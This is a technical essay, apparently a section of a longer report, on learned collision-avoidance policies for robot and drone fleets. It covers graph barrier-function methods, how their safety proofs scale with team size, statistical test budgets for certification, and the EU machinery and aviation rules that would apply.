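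This choice of h works only for robots that can change speed instantly. Suppose two robots are 0.2 metres from touching, driving toward each other at 1 metre per second each, and neither can brake harder than 1 metre per second squared. Each needs half a metre to stop, so they will collide if they can only brake. A valid h must already be negative in any state where no manoeuvre can prevent a collision. Finding every such state is difficult for vehicles with momentum, which is one reason to learn h instead of writing it by hand.

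### A function that depends only on neighbours

An ordinary barrier function takes in the state of the whole team, so a function for eight robots has no input for a ninth. *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (Zhang, Garg and Fan, 2023) introduced the graph control barrier function (GCBF). Each agent computes its own value from whatever is within its sensing radius.

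Their safety theorem was limited to one team size at a time, and it required h to be positive in every state without a collision. No such function exists if a collision is already unavoidable in some of those states, as in the braking example.

Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, addressed both. Their function takes in an agent and its nearest neighbours, up to M agents in total. M − 1 is the largest number of neighbours that can fit within the sensing radius R without a collision. The condition becomes

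ḣᵢ ≥ −α hᵢ for every agent i, where hᵢ = h(agent i and its neighbours)

The rate ḣᵢ includes the neighbours' movements as well as the agent's own, but Xiao and colleagues' laser-based filter treats other robots as stationary.

Neighbours come and go, and a newcomer could make hᵢ jump from positive to negative. Zhang and colleagues therefore require that a neighbour at distance R has no effect on hᵢ, and that small movements there have no effect either. One form that meets both requirements is

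hᵢ = ξ₁( Σⱼ w(xᵢ, xⱼ) ξ₂(xᵢ, xⱼ) )

where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are functions such as neural networks, and the weight w falls smoothly to zero as neighbour j approaches distance R.

In practice, the weights are computed with attention. The trained weights approached zero near the edge of the sensing range, although training did not explicitly enforce this. But softmax gives every neighbour a weight above zero, so the network can only approximate the requirement that the weight be zero at the edge.

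### The theorem and its proof

The GCBF+ theorem guarantees that a team of any size stays free of collisions forever, on these assumptions:

- The barrier condition can be met for every agent in every possible state, in teams of every size from M upwards.
- No agent is touching another agent or an obstacle when hᵢ is zero or more for the whole team.
- The team starts with hᵢ at zero or more for every agent.
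- Every agent follows controls that meet the condition and don't jump as the state changes.
- The sensing radius is long enough for an agent to avoid whatever comes into range.

The last assumption limits speed. In the simulations, R is 0.5 and each robot has a radius of 0.05, which we can read as metres. Two robots approaching head-on therefore have a gap of 0.4 metres between their edges when they first sense each other. If both are moving at speed v and brake at 1 metre per second squared, each travels v²/2 before stopping, so together they need v². They can stop in time only if v is below about 0.63 metres per second.

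The proof follows one agent through time:

1. Split time into intervals during which no agent's set of neighbours changes.
2. At the start of an interval, every hᵢ is zero or more. The barrier condition keeps it there until the interval ends.
3. When a neighbour arrives or leaves, it does so at distance R, where it has no effect on hᵢ. The value therefore doesn't jump, and the next interval also starts at zero or more.
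4. Repeat for all later intervals.

The argument is the same for each agent however many others there are.

The proof assumes continuous time, but a real controller updates in steps. Zhang and colleagues also tested a hand-designed barrier method for robots that accelerate. That method has its own safety proof, yet its safety rate in simulation was slightly below 100 percent. They suspect that the time steps caused the remaining collisions.

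### Why eight robots can't cover every case

The GCBF+ theorem covers teams of any size partly because its first assumption already requires the condition to hold in teams of every size. An engineer can't check infinitely many sizes, but a later theorem reduces the task to checking one size. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) present this theorem and their method, DGPPO, in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control*.

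DGPPO works in time steps, so its barrier condition compares h now with h one step later. With the sign arranged as above, and with the setting used in the experiments, the condition is

h(next step) ≥ 0.7 × h(now)

The safety margin may therefore shrink by at most 30 percent per step. To check this for one agent, an engineer needs to know what the agent will observe at the next step:

1. Let d be the farthest that any agent can move in one step. An agent must now be within R + 2d to be in range at the next step, since both agents may move towards each other.
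2. Where that agent moves depends on its own observation, which covers everything within R of it.
3. So nothing farther away than R + 2d + R = 2R + 2d can make a difference.

Let N̄ be the largest number of agents that fit in a ball of radius 2R + 2d without colliding. The theorem states that if the condition holds for every arrangement of N̄ agents, it also holds for any larger team. The theorem assumes that each agent's movement depends only on its own state and action, which rules out robots that push each other or carry something together.

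Smaller teams need no separate check if there is enough room, because eight robots behave like eight members of a much larger team whose other members are out of range.

DGPPO's simulations also used a sensing radius of 0.5 metres and a robot radius of 0.05 metres. If the distance moved per step is negligible, the ball has a radius of 1 metre. In two dimensions, its area is 400 times that of one robot, but a honeycomb pattern fits only 367 robots because round robots leave gaps between them.

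The number is higher for faster robots. With time steps of 0.03 seconds, a speed of 1 metre per second gives a radius of 1.06 metres and about 450 robots by area. At 10 metres per second, which the simulator allows, the number is 1,024. For drones in three dimensions, a ball of radius 1 metre has 8,000 times the volume of one drone, and roughly 6,000 drones would fit.

GCBF+, by contrast, was trained with eight robots. The theorem doesn't require training with 400, because training is only a way of finding the barrier function h. But eight robots can't produce most of the arrangements in which the condition has to hold. Shortening the sensing range R wouldn't solve this, because R must be greater than the width of a robot, and even at that limit 19 robots fit in the ball.

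The warehouse robots in the earlier examples are 0.6 metres wide and have a sensing range of 5 metres, so the same calculation gives about 1,100 robots by area. No operator would crowd a warehouse that densely, but the proof covers every possible arrangement.

### What training establishes

A trained network is a candidate for h. Zhang and colleagues use that word themselves. GCBF+ collects sample states from simulation and penalises the network whenever it breaks one of three rules:

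- h should be positive in states labelled safe.
- h should be negative in states labelled unsafe.
- h should meet the barrier condition in all sampled states.

Each rule includes a small margin so that training favors networks that satisfy the rule by more than the minimum. If the penalty falls to zero, the network satisfies the rules at the sampled points, but it may still violate them between those points.

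The samples can't come close to covering every state. An agent that moves in two dimensions with limited acceleration has four numbers in its state, two for position and two for velocity, so eight agents have 32. Testing only ten values of each number would take 10³² checks for eight agents and 10¹⁶⁰⁰ for 400.

Even the safety labels in GCBF+ are approximate. For most vehicles, it labels a state safe if the agent avoids collisions for 32 steps, about one second, under the current policy. A collision may still follow later. The safety rate dropped when Zhang and colleagues looked only four steps ahead.

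The control policy is another network, trained to imitate an optimiser that finds the safe action closest to the one a simple goal-seeking controller proposes. In operation, GCBF+ runs the policy without the optimiser, because the optimiser would need to choose all the agents' actions together, which takes too much computation for a large team. As a result, nothing corrects an action that breaks the barrier condition.

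DGPPO instead builds its barrier function from a fixed policy. It assigns each state a value, which is the worst violation that will ever occur if the agents follow that policy from there. It can't get worse as the agents continue, since it already accounts for every later state. Zhang and colleagues prove that this value is a valid barrier function.

For a version that each agent can compute on its own, however, the researchers assume that the value depends only on what the agent can observe now. This is a demanding assumption, because a robot that is currently out of range may cause a collision ten seconds later. The network also has to learn the value from samples, and the researchers acknowledge that it is hard to learn one that meets the condition in all states.

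A formal check could close the gap by covering whole ranges of inputs instead of single points, but Zhang and colleagues consider this difficult, if not impossible, for their networks. They cite a proof that verifying neural networks is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

### Results with more than 1,000 agents

Zhang and colleagues trained GCBF+ with eight agents and eight obstacles, then tested it without obstacles on teams of 8 to 1,024 agents in a fixed area. They used three random seeds for training and 32 sets of starting positions and goals. The safety rate is the share of agents that never collide, and the success rates are also calculated per agent.

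With more than 1,000 agents, the safety rate was over 80 percent. This was the best of the methods compared, but up to about 200 agents could still have collided in a single run. The theorem rules out collisions if all its assumptions hold, so any collision means that at least one of them failed. The network may have violated the barrier condition, the random starting positions may have been outside its safe region, or the time steps may have been too long.

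Success also depended on the vehicle. In the simulations with realistic car and drone dynamics, GCBF+ had a success rate of over 55 percent, compared with less than 10 percent for the 2023 method.

In another set of tests, GCBF+ succeeded with more than 98 percent of 1,024 agents in arenas with 128 obstacles. These arenas were much larger, which may explain why the success rate was higher than in the tests without obstacles. The table compares the average number of other agents within sensing range, calculated from the size of each arena and ignoring the walls.

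| Test with 1,024 agents | Neighbours in training | Neighbours in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D robots, no obstacles | 0.3 | 12.6 |
| Cars, no obstacles | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| Drones, no obstacles | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| Simple 2D robots, 128 obstacles | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Drones, 128 obstacles | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The drones in the last row had fewer neighbours than in training, and the obstacles were sparser, at about one per 14 cubic metres compared with one per cubic metre in training. The 98 percent is therefore evidence that GCBF+ works for a large team at low density, but it is little evidence of how well the method works when drones are crowded together.

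The cars had fewer neighbours than the simple robots but a lower success rate, so crowding isn't the only thing that affects the success rate. Cars can't move sideways, which leaves them fewer ways to avoid each other.

The 2023 tests separate team size from crowding more cleanly. Zhang and colleagues trained the original GCBF with 16 agents and enlarged the team in three ways:

- In a fixed area, between 50 and 100 percent of agents succeeded in teams of more than 1,000, depending on the vehicle.
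- At constant density, success still declined. Trips were longer in the larger areas, so each agent met more of the others.
- At constant density with trips of at most 4 units, the lowest success rates were 97.1 percent for simple cars, 99.7 percent for cars with realistic steering and 99.5 percent for drones.

Team size made almost no difference when the number of encounters per agent stayed the same. This agrees with the results on carry-over from small teams, and it doesn't depend on a valid proof. In another test, with up to 64 cars and 32 moving obstacles, GCBF's success rate was over 15 percentage points higher than that of an earlier barrier method, although GCBF had trained with 64 agents for that test.

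GCBF+ also controlled six real drones, which swapped places across a circle in 32 trials without a collision. At 95 percent confidence, that result is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 9 percent per trial.

### Safe but stuck

The theorem guarantees safety but not liveness. A team whose robots all stand still forever satisfies the barrier condition, because no hᵢ changes.

In the GCBF+ tests, the share of agents reaching their goals fell as the arena became more crowded. Two of the other methods kept that share near 100 percent but had more collisions. One of them, a reinforcement-learning method called InforMARL, was rewarded for each arrival, so its training favored getting out of deadlocks.

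GCBF+ has no such reward. It relies on the simple controller to reach the goal and changes that controller's actions only as much as safety requires. Zhang and colleagues say deadlocks are a likely cause of the decline and suggest adding a high-level planner to resolve them. Grover and colleagues had already proved that safety filters of this kind can leave two robots stuck face to face.

Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning*, reproduced the problem with only four agents and four obstacles in a 2 × 2 metre area. Under GCBF+, one agent deadlocked in each of two scenes, and an agent hit an obstacle in a third. Under their method, HJB-GNN, all four agents reached their goals in all three scenes.

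HJB-GNN replaces the fixed goal-seeking controller with a learned one. It learns a value function V, which estimates the total future cost of reaching the goal from the agent's current position. The action then has the form

u = −K (∇V − λ ∇h)

where ∇V and ∇h are the slopes of the two functions and K depends on how the vehicle moves and how costly control effort is. The first term moves the agent towards its goal, and the second moves it away from danger. The weight λ is zero when the goal-seeking action already meets the barrier condition. Otherwise, λ is just large enough to meet it.

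Like GCBF+, HJB-GNN was trained with eight agents. In tests with 256 and 1,024 agents, it had higher rates of safety and of safe arrival than GCBF+, and its lead grew as the researchers added obstacles. Eight real drones also swapped places around large obstacles without colliding or getting stuck.

Wang and colleagues prove that the formula keeps agents safe and gets them to their goals in a team of any size. The proof makes two strong assumptions. The first is that a smooth optimal value function V exists and depends only on the agent's own position relative to its goal, even though a neighbour in the way should make the goal harder to reach. The second is that an agent's action can always change h by at least some minimum amount.

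If two robots have to pass each other in a single-lane aisle with no side space, no controller can get both to their goals. Since the theorem guarantees that the robots reach their goals, its assumptions must fail in this case.

The formula also resembles a safety filter, because it gives the action closest to the goal-seeking one that still meets the barrier condition, with distance measured by control cost. The learned V can steer around a fixed obstacle better than a simple controller, but the formula alone offers no obvious way for two robots to decide which goes first. The trained policy takes its neighbours into account, so it may have learned more than the formula contains. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem that the method reduces deadlocks.

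### Checking every team size up to a cutoff

Parameterised verification means proving a property for every number of agents at once. One way is to find a cutoff, a team size c such that if the property holds for every team up to c, it holds for all larger teams too. The engineer then only has to check a finite number of cases. DGPPO's theorem provides a cutoff of c = N̄ for the barrier condition.

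Suppose robots move one at a time, and a robot may enter a crossing only when it is empty. The property to prove is that two robots are never in the crossing together. Here the cutoff is two. If a sequence of moves ends with two robots in the crossing, all the other robots can be deleted and the remaining moves are still allowed, because removing a robot never prevents another from entering. So if a team of any size could violate the property, a team of two could as well.

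Now suppose the learned policy also makes a robot enter an occupied crossing whenever at least three others are waiting behind it. Teams of two, three and four pass every check. With five robots, one can be in the crossing while another enters with three behind it, and the property fails. An engineer who assumed a cutoff of four would approve this unsafe policy.

The same can happen with deadlock. In the 12-cell loop described earlier, traffic stops only when a twelfth robot joins, so checks with up to 11 robots won't reveal the deadlock.

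A cutoff therefore needs its own proof, based on how the agents affect each other. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen showed in 1986 that no algorithm can decide such questions for every system. Researchers instead look for cutoffs in restricted kinds of systems, as Panagiotis Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio have done for swarms of robots that follow rules with a finite number of states.

A large cutoff may also be useless in practice. If each robot has ten possible states, eight robots have 10⁸ joint states, which a computer can search. With 400 robots there are 10⁴⁰⁰. When the robots are identical, it is enough to count how many are in each state, but that still leaves about 8 × 10¹⁷ combinations. Learned policies are even harder to check because their inputs are usually continuous, and the checker has to analyse a neural network as well as the robots' movements.

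An operator can lower the cutoff by limiting how many robots come close together. DGPPO's cutoff is the number of robots that could fit in a ball of radius 2R + 2d. If a traffic rule always keeps the number of robots in such a ball to eight or fewer, the same proof works with eight in place of 400. The engineer would then have to verify the network for eight robots and show that the traffic rule never fails. If the rule makes robots queue, it may create new deadlocks, which the safety proof doesn't cover.

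## What safety certification would have to show

Training doesn't establish the assumptions behind the safety proofs, so an engineer who wants approval for eight robots has to rely largely on tests. The results can go into an assurance case, which *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (2022) describes as a structured argument that links safety claims to a body of evidence. An assessor then checks each claim. "The policy coordinates the robots safely" is too vague to check because it leaves out the number of robots, the floor they use, and whether a robot that never arrives counts as safe.

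### Claims that an assessor can check

For the warehouse robots, the claims might look like this. The numbers are only examples.

| Subject | Claim |
|---|---|
| Team size | 4 to 8 robots |
| Density | At most 2 robots per 100 m² of free floor |
| Neighbour count | At most 4 other robots within 5 metres of any robot |
| Layout | Three named floor plans |
| Collisions | Fewer than 1 episode in 1,000 |
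| Completion | At least 99 percent of episodes finish within the time limit |
| Leaving the range | The system admits no more robots and alerts a supervisor within 1 second |
| Changes | New tests before a ninth robot joins or a retrained policy runs |

Team size, density, neighbour count and layout together define the operating range, the conditions within which the engineer claims the system works. A limit on average density alone would still allow all eight robots to crowd around one workstation, but the neighbour limit excludes that case. The robots must also be able to stay within the neighbour limit in practice. If eight robots are at random positions in the 400 m² hall, each has five or more neighbours about 0.4 percent of the time, or 15 seconds in every hour. Robots that bunch up in aisles would exceed the limit more often. Either the operator needs a traffic rule that prevents a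 robot from having a fifth neighbour, or the engineer needs tests that cover that case.

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives requirements of this kind for a swarm of robots that stores and fetches coats at public events. In a day without faults, the swarm must have less than one collision at over 0.5 metres per second. Fewer than 10 percent of the robots may be stationary outside the delivery area at any time, and a robot counts as stationary after 10 seconds without moving. Each robot outside that area must move at least once every 100 seconds. The swarm must meet its requirements at densities of up to four objects per square metre, counting boxes and robots together.

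These limits are easy to check, but some change in meaning as the team grows. Two deadlocked robots are 25 percent of a team of eight but less than 10 percent of a team of 21, so in the larger team only the 100-second rule would detect them. Neither rule detects a livelock, because robots that drive back and forth are moving. A claim about progress towards the goal would cover both deadlock and livelock. Abeywickrama and colleagues list swarm size as a safety metric, but none of their example requirements sets a maximum for it.

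Certification needs separate claims about collisions and task completion because a system can do well on one and badly on the other. *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* (2026), a study of navigation with failing sensors, warns that robots can avoid collisions by stalling. One network reached its goal in 85 percent of runs under normal conditions and averaged 8.3 collisions. Under unfamiliar conditions, it never reached its goal but averaged only 4.9. The opposite happened in *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026), where swarms of 16 robots explored almost their whole environment, but one controller had an average inter-robot collision rate of 35 percent.

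Certification would also have to test how the system responds when it leaves the range. An engineer could add a ninth robot, or crowd six around one workstation, 300 times. If the system responds correctly every time, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 1 percent.

A human supervisor can't be the only response to a jam. In Abeywickrama and colleagues' setup, each trained person monitors 5 to 20 robots, and fewer than five robots may request that person's help at once. A jam of eight robots would immediately exceed that limit. Stopping and restarting the robots may not clear the jam either, because a deterministic policy may repeat the moves that caused it.

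### A test budget

To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 episode in 1,000 has a collision, the engineer needs about 3,000 episodes without one. That covers a single condition, such as six robots at one density on one floor plan. Five team sizes, four densities and three layouts make 60 conditions, so the total is

5 × 4 × 3 × 3,000 = 180,000 episodes

At two minutes each, 180,000 runs would take 6,000 hours, or 250 days of non-stop driving. A simulator running 100 times faster than real time would need 60 hours.

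Spreading 3,000 episodes over all 60 conditions would take much less testing, but finding no collisions would then bound only the average collision rate across them. Each condition would get 50 episodes, so one with a collision rate of 2 percent, 20 times the limit, would still have a 36 percent chance of producing no collisions.

A plan that allows no collisions also rejects good policies. Suppose a policy collides once in 10,000 episodes in every condition, a tenth of the rate in the claim. The table shows its chances of passing under two plans, both of which support the claim of fewer than 1 collision in 1,000 episodes for each condition.

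| Test for each condition | Total episodes | Chance of passing one condition | Chance of passing all 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 episodes, no collisions | 180,000 | 74% | Almost zero |
| 10,000 episodes, at most 4 collisions | 600,000 | 99.6% | 80% |

The engineer therefore needs either a larger test or a policy far safer than claimed. To have a 90 percent chance of passing all 60 conditions under the smaller plan, the policy would have to collide no more than about once in 1.7 million episodes.

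The chance of certifying unsafe conditions also depends on what the engineer does when a condition fails. If approval requires passing all 60, a condition with a true collision rate of 1 in 1,000 has only a 5 percent chance of being approved. But if the engineer drops the failed conditions from the operating range and certifies the rest, more unsafe ones can pass by luck. If 20 conditions have that collision rate, one of them will pass on average.

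The same episodes can support the completion claim. If at most 20 of 3,000 episodes end in a timeout, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that the true timeout rate is below 1 percent. Xiao and colleagues tested an eight-robot system that timed out in 32 percent of trials, which would mean about 960 timeouts in 3,000 episodes.

Abeywickrama and colleagues consider motor faults in half the swarm and communication faults in a tenth of it. Testing each fault in every condition, as well as normal operation, would triple the number of episodes to 540,000.

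A precise safety claim can take years to confirm. One proposed requirement is that communication faults increase high-impact collisions by less than 0.1 percent across a day's operation. The normal limit is less than one such collision a day, so the permitted increase is less than one collision in 1,000 days. Confirming a rate that low would take about 3,000 days of operation, even if no collisions occurred.

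### Simulation, worst-case search and extrapolation

Only simulation can supply episodes on this scale, so the assessor also needs evidence that the simulator resembles the real robots. Xiao and colleagues simulated a laser scanner that covers the 180 degrees in front of the robot, but the four TurtleBot3 robots in their physical test had 360-degree scanners. The failure rates from their simulation may therefore not apply to the real robots, even when the number of robots is the same.

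Real trials can reveal such a mismatch but can't replace simulated ones. When Gadipudi and colleagues flew small drones without a safety filter, every drone reached its goal without contact in 17 of 18 flights. With so few flights, the true failure rate could be as high as 24 percent. Only two of the successful flights had five drones, and the other 15 had three.

Some claims are better checked by calculation than by repeated trials. To calculate how long a robot is likely to stand still, Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest describing its behaviour as a small set of states, with a probability for each change from one state to another. A neural network doesn't come with such a set of states, so an engineer would have to build a simplified model of the policy and show that it matches the policy itself.

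Worst-case search deliberately looks for failures that random episodes can miss. Suppose two robots meet in a long single-lane aisle in 1 of every 5,000 random episodes, and always deadlock. A test of 3,000 random episodes has a 55 percent chance of missing that meeting. A search that varies the starting positions to make robots block each other could find it quickly, as the adaptive stress tests found conflicts among three aircraft.

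A search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens in normal operation. A search that finds no failure may have missed one, and the number of arrangements to search grows quickly with the size of the team. It therefore makes sense to search for dangerous conditions, add them to the test, and estimate the failure rates from random episodes.

Extrapolating from smaller teams would save the most testing, but it works only if reliability changes gradually as the team grows. Three of the policies that Gadipudi and colleagues tested had no collisions with three agents, but with 16 their collision rates ranged from 2 to 13 percent. The three-agent results did not indicate which policy would do best in the larger team.

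A longer series of tests without failures can also mislead. In another of their layouts, where every agent has to cross the centre of the arena, a policy trained with three agents had no collisions in teams of up to twelve, but did in larger teams. An engineer who had tested every size up to twelve would have had no failures to estimate a trend from.

Jams can start even more abruptly. The 12-cell loop stops only when the twelfth robot joins, and the RAILGUN network's success in the warehouse collapsed between 64 and 128 robots. A curve fitted to the smallest teams would have missed both failures. Small-team tests are still an easy way to reject bad policies early. But to use them as evidence for a larger team, the engineer would need a proven cutoff or another reason why extra robots don't change what each robot faces locally.

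### What current rules ask for

Aviation rules come closest to the idea of an operating range. Guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, covers the operational domain of a system and the operational design domain of its learned component. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) offer what they call a first rigorous characterisation of such domains. Team size could be one of the conditions that define such a domain. But according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA's framework gives limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into evidence about its learned component.

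EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), they cover AI that assists people and AI that works with them, including systems based on supervised and unsupervised learning. Drones that coordinate without a person may fall outside both categories. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

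The main industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, isn't finished. EUROCAE and SAE International are writing it jointly to cover the development and assurance of aeronautical systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. By late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. A separate report on reinforcement learning, the method used to train many coordination policies, will include a gap analysis for the standard and has a target of 30 June 2027.

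Warehouse robots in Europe come under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 according to IBF Solutions. It introduces the role of supervisor for autonomous mobile machinery. CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published* explains that the machine must send the supervisor information and alerts, and that the supervisor can stop and restart it.

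The regulation also makes outside assessment compulsory for some learned safety components. The European Parliament's summary, *Regulation on machinery products*, describes them as components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that this includes a policy that no longer learns once it is in use, because its behaviour evolved during training. This is the company's interpretation, not an official ruling.

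The EU AI Act, which covers AI in general, sets extra requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. An amendment in July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed these requirements and changed how they apply to machinery. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must write the relevant requirements into the Machinery Regulation. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers should, in principle, no longer need separate assessments under the two laws. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the revised dates for the high-risk rules.

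| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to stand-alone systems, for example in employment or education |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules apply to AI in products that remain directly under them, and the new AI requirements for machinery must apply by this date |

The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component. An AI system fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended solely for performance optimisation or automation. A manufacturer could therefore describe a learned policy as a way to deliver shelves faster and leave collision avoidance to a hand-written filter. That description would be hard to defend if the robots rely on the policy to avoid people or each other. The explanation of safety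 functions appears in a recital, the introductory part of the law, so borderline cases may remain open.

Two other standards apply more directly to autonomous machines. ISO 3691-4 sets safety requirements for driverless industrial trucks and their systems. UL 4600 asks the developer of an autonomous product for a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety.

None of the provisions described here makes the number of interacting learned agents a condition of approval. This conclusion is less certain for the standards than for the EU definitions. Abeywickrama and colleagues concluded in 2023 that neither UL 4600 nor EASA's guidance at the time targeted robot swarms, and that ISO's service and industrial robot standards cover individual robots but not swarm-level safety. Their list of ISO standards doesn't include ISO 3691-4, so their review doesn't rule out fleet-level conditions in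 that standard. ED-324 could also change before publication.

### Certifying the filter alone

One approach is to certify a simple filter or monitor and leave the learned policy uncertified. A filter can consist of a few geometric checks, which an engineer can analyse without examining a neural network. Xiao and colleagues describe their laser-based check as a "geometrically verifiable safety function". The filter's approval could remain valid after the policy is retrained, because the filter checks every action whichever policy proposes it. A hand-written filter has no learned behaviour, so it falls outside the Machinery Regulation's category for self-evolving safety components.

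This works only if the filter is safe in the larger team. *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (2026) studies a filter that mixes each robot's proposed action with a backup action. When robots chose their mixtures independently, some actions passed the check locally but failed it when the robots carried them out together. Choosing one mixture for each group of interacting robots eliminated these failures in the tests, but in dense traffic the robots had to switch fully to the backup more often.

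The filter also has to finish its calculations in time. During training, Gadipudi and colleagues used a central filter that solves one optimisation problem for the whole team. The calculation took 0.3 milliseconds with three agents and 16.9 milliseconds with 20, out of a control step of 50 milliseconds. If the time kept growing as the same power of team size, about 33 agents would use up the whole step. A certificate for such a filter therefore needs a maximum team size, even though no part of the filter is learned.

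Timeouts are a harder problem for this approach. An assessor who checked only for collisions might approve Xiao and colleagues' system, even though its robots often failed to reach their goals. A progress monitor would show that the robots were jammed, but it would not free them.

A certified recovery method, such as a planner that takes over from stuck robots, could fill part of this gap. But the learned policy still affects how often jams form and how many robots they involve, so the engineer would have to test the planner with that policy and repeat the completion tests after retraining. A warehouse operator might accept a weaker completion claim and send someone to clear the occasional jam, but an aircraft that can't stop in the air needs a much stronger claim.

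### Demanding evidence about the policy

The alternative is to require evidence that the policy itself behaves safely. Gadipudi and colleagues show what some of that evidence could look like. They measure how far the policy's action falls short of the barrier condition and call this shortfall the residual. For robots that can change velocity instantly, the residual is the extra speed at which the policy closes a gap, beyond what the condition allows. If it never exceeds ν, then

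h(t) ≥ −ν/α at all times

where h is the distance left before the robots reach their safety margin and α is the constant in the barrier condition. Suppose α is 1 per second and the margin is 0.1 metres wide. A policy that always closes the gap at most 0.05 metres per second too fast can use up only half the margin, so the robots don't touch. The error doesn't build up over a longer episode.

This gives an assessor a quantity to check before any collision. Gadipudi and colleagues also prove that the residual is small if the policy closely imitates a training filter that meets the condition. They checked their bounds on 75 trained policies, and every bound held.

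The guarantee is harder to apply to a larger team. The proof's bound on the probability of a collision assumes that no situation occurs much more often in operation than in the training samples. This assumption fails if a situation that could occur in operation never appeared in the samples. Samples with three agents don't contain arrangements of 20, so the evidence for teams of 20 comes from simulation, not from this proof.

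The bound also applies to only one pair of robots at one time step. Eight robots form 28 pairs, and a two-minute episode has 2,400 steps of 0.05 seconds. If the engineer adds up the bounds for every pair and step, the bounds must average about 1 in 67 million to keep the total below 1 collision in 1,000 episodes.

For robots with momentum, errors from the time steps can use up most of the margin, so safety was measured by experiment instead. The drone flights and the tests with up to 20 agents all used policies trained for robots with momentum.

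This proof, like a collision filter, doesn't cover deadlock, because two robots that stop in front of each other have no residual. Evidence about the policy therefore has to include completion tests at each team size, repeated whenever the policy is retrained. This takes more work than certifying a filter, but it addresses failures that a collision filter doesn't prevent.

The two approaches can support different claims about the same system. A proven filter can support the claim about collisions for the team sizes and densities its proof covers. Whether the robots finish their tasks depends on how the policy, filter and layout work together, so the engineer has to test them as one system. Engineers can also gather evidence about the policy while the filter is running, because each robot can calculate its own share of the residual. Gadipudi and colleagues plan to monitor the residual during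 operation to decide where the policy needs more training.

### When the fleet grows

If the certificate covers four to eight robots, the operator can add robots up to the eighth without new evidence, as long as density, neighbour count and layout stay within the certified range. A ninth robot needs new tests at all four densities on all three layouts. Those 12 conditions require 36,000 episodes, or 1,200 hours at two minutes per episode. If the engineer also retrains the policy to handle nine robots, the original 60 conditions need retesting too, which brings the total to 216,000 episodes.

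Some of the work done to certify a smaller team may still be usable for a larger one. *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* proposes building assurance cases from modules, so that engineers can update the argument when systems join together. Adding another robot wouldn't change the braking tests for the first, for example. But modules about individual robots aren't enough to show that the team is safe, because actions that are acceptable separately may fail together.

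EU law may not require new approval when a fleet grows. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change is a "substantial modification" only if it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it. The change must also require either new protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system or extra measures for stability or strength.

Suppose the manufacturer planned for eight robots and the operator runs twelve. If collisions become more likely but the remedy doesn't change the safety control system, the definition doesn't seem to apply. An increase in timeouts alone would fall outside it unless the stuck robots create a hazard, for example by blocking an exit.

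It's also unclear whether the fleet counts as one machine. The regulation's definition of a machine includes groups of machines "arranged and controlled so that they function as an integral whole". A fleet with a central traffic computer fits that description better than a fleet whose robots make their own decisions. If each robot is a separate machine, adding another may not modify any of the existing ones.

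The manufacturer can reduce this uncertainty by stating the operating range in the instructions for use, which have to cover the machine's intended use and any precautions. If the instructions set a maximum of eight robots, it would at least be clear that adding a ninth takes the system outside its tested range.
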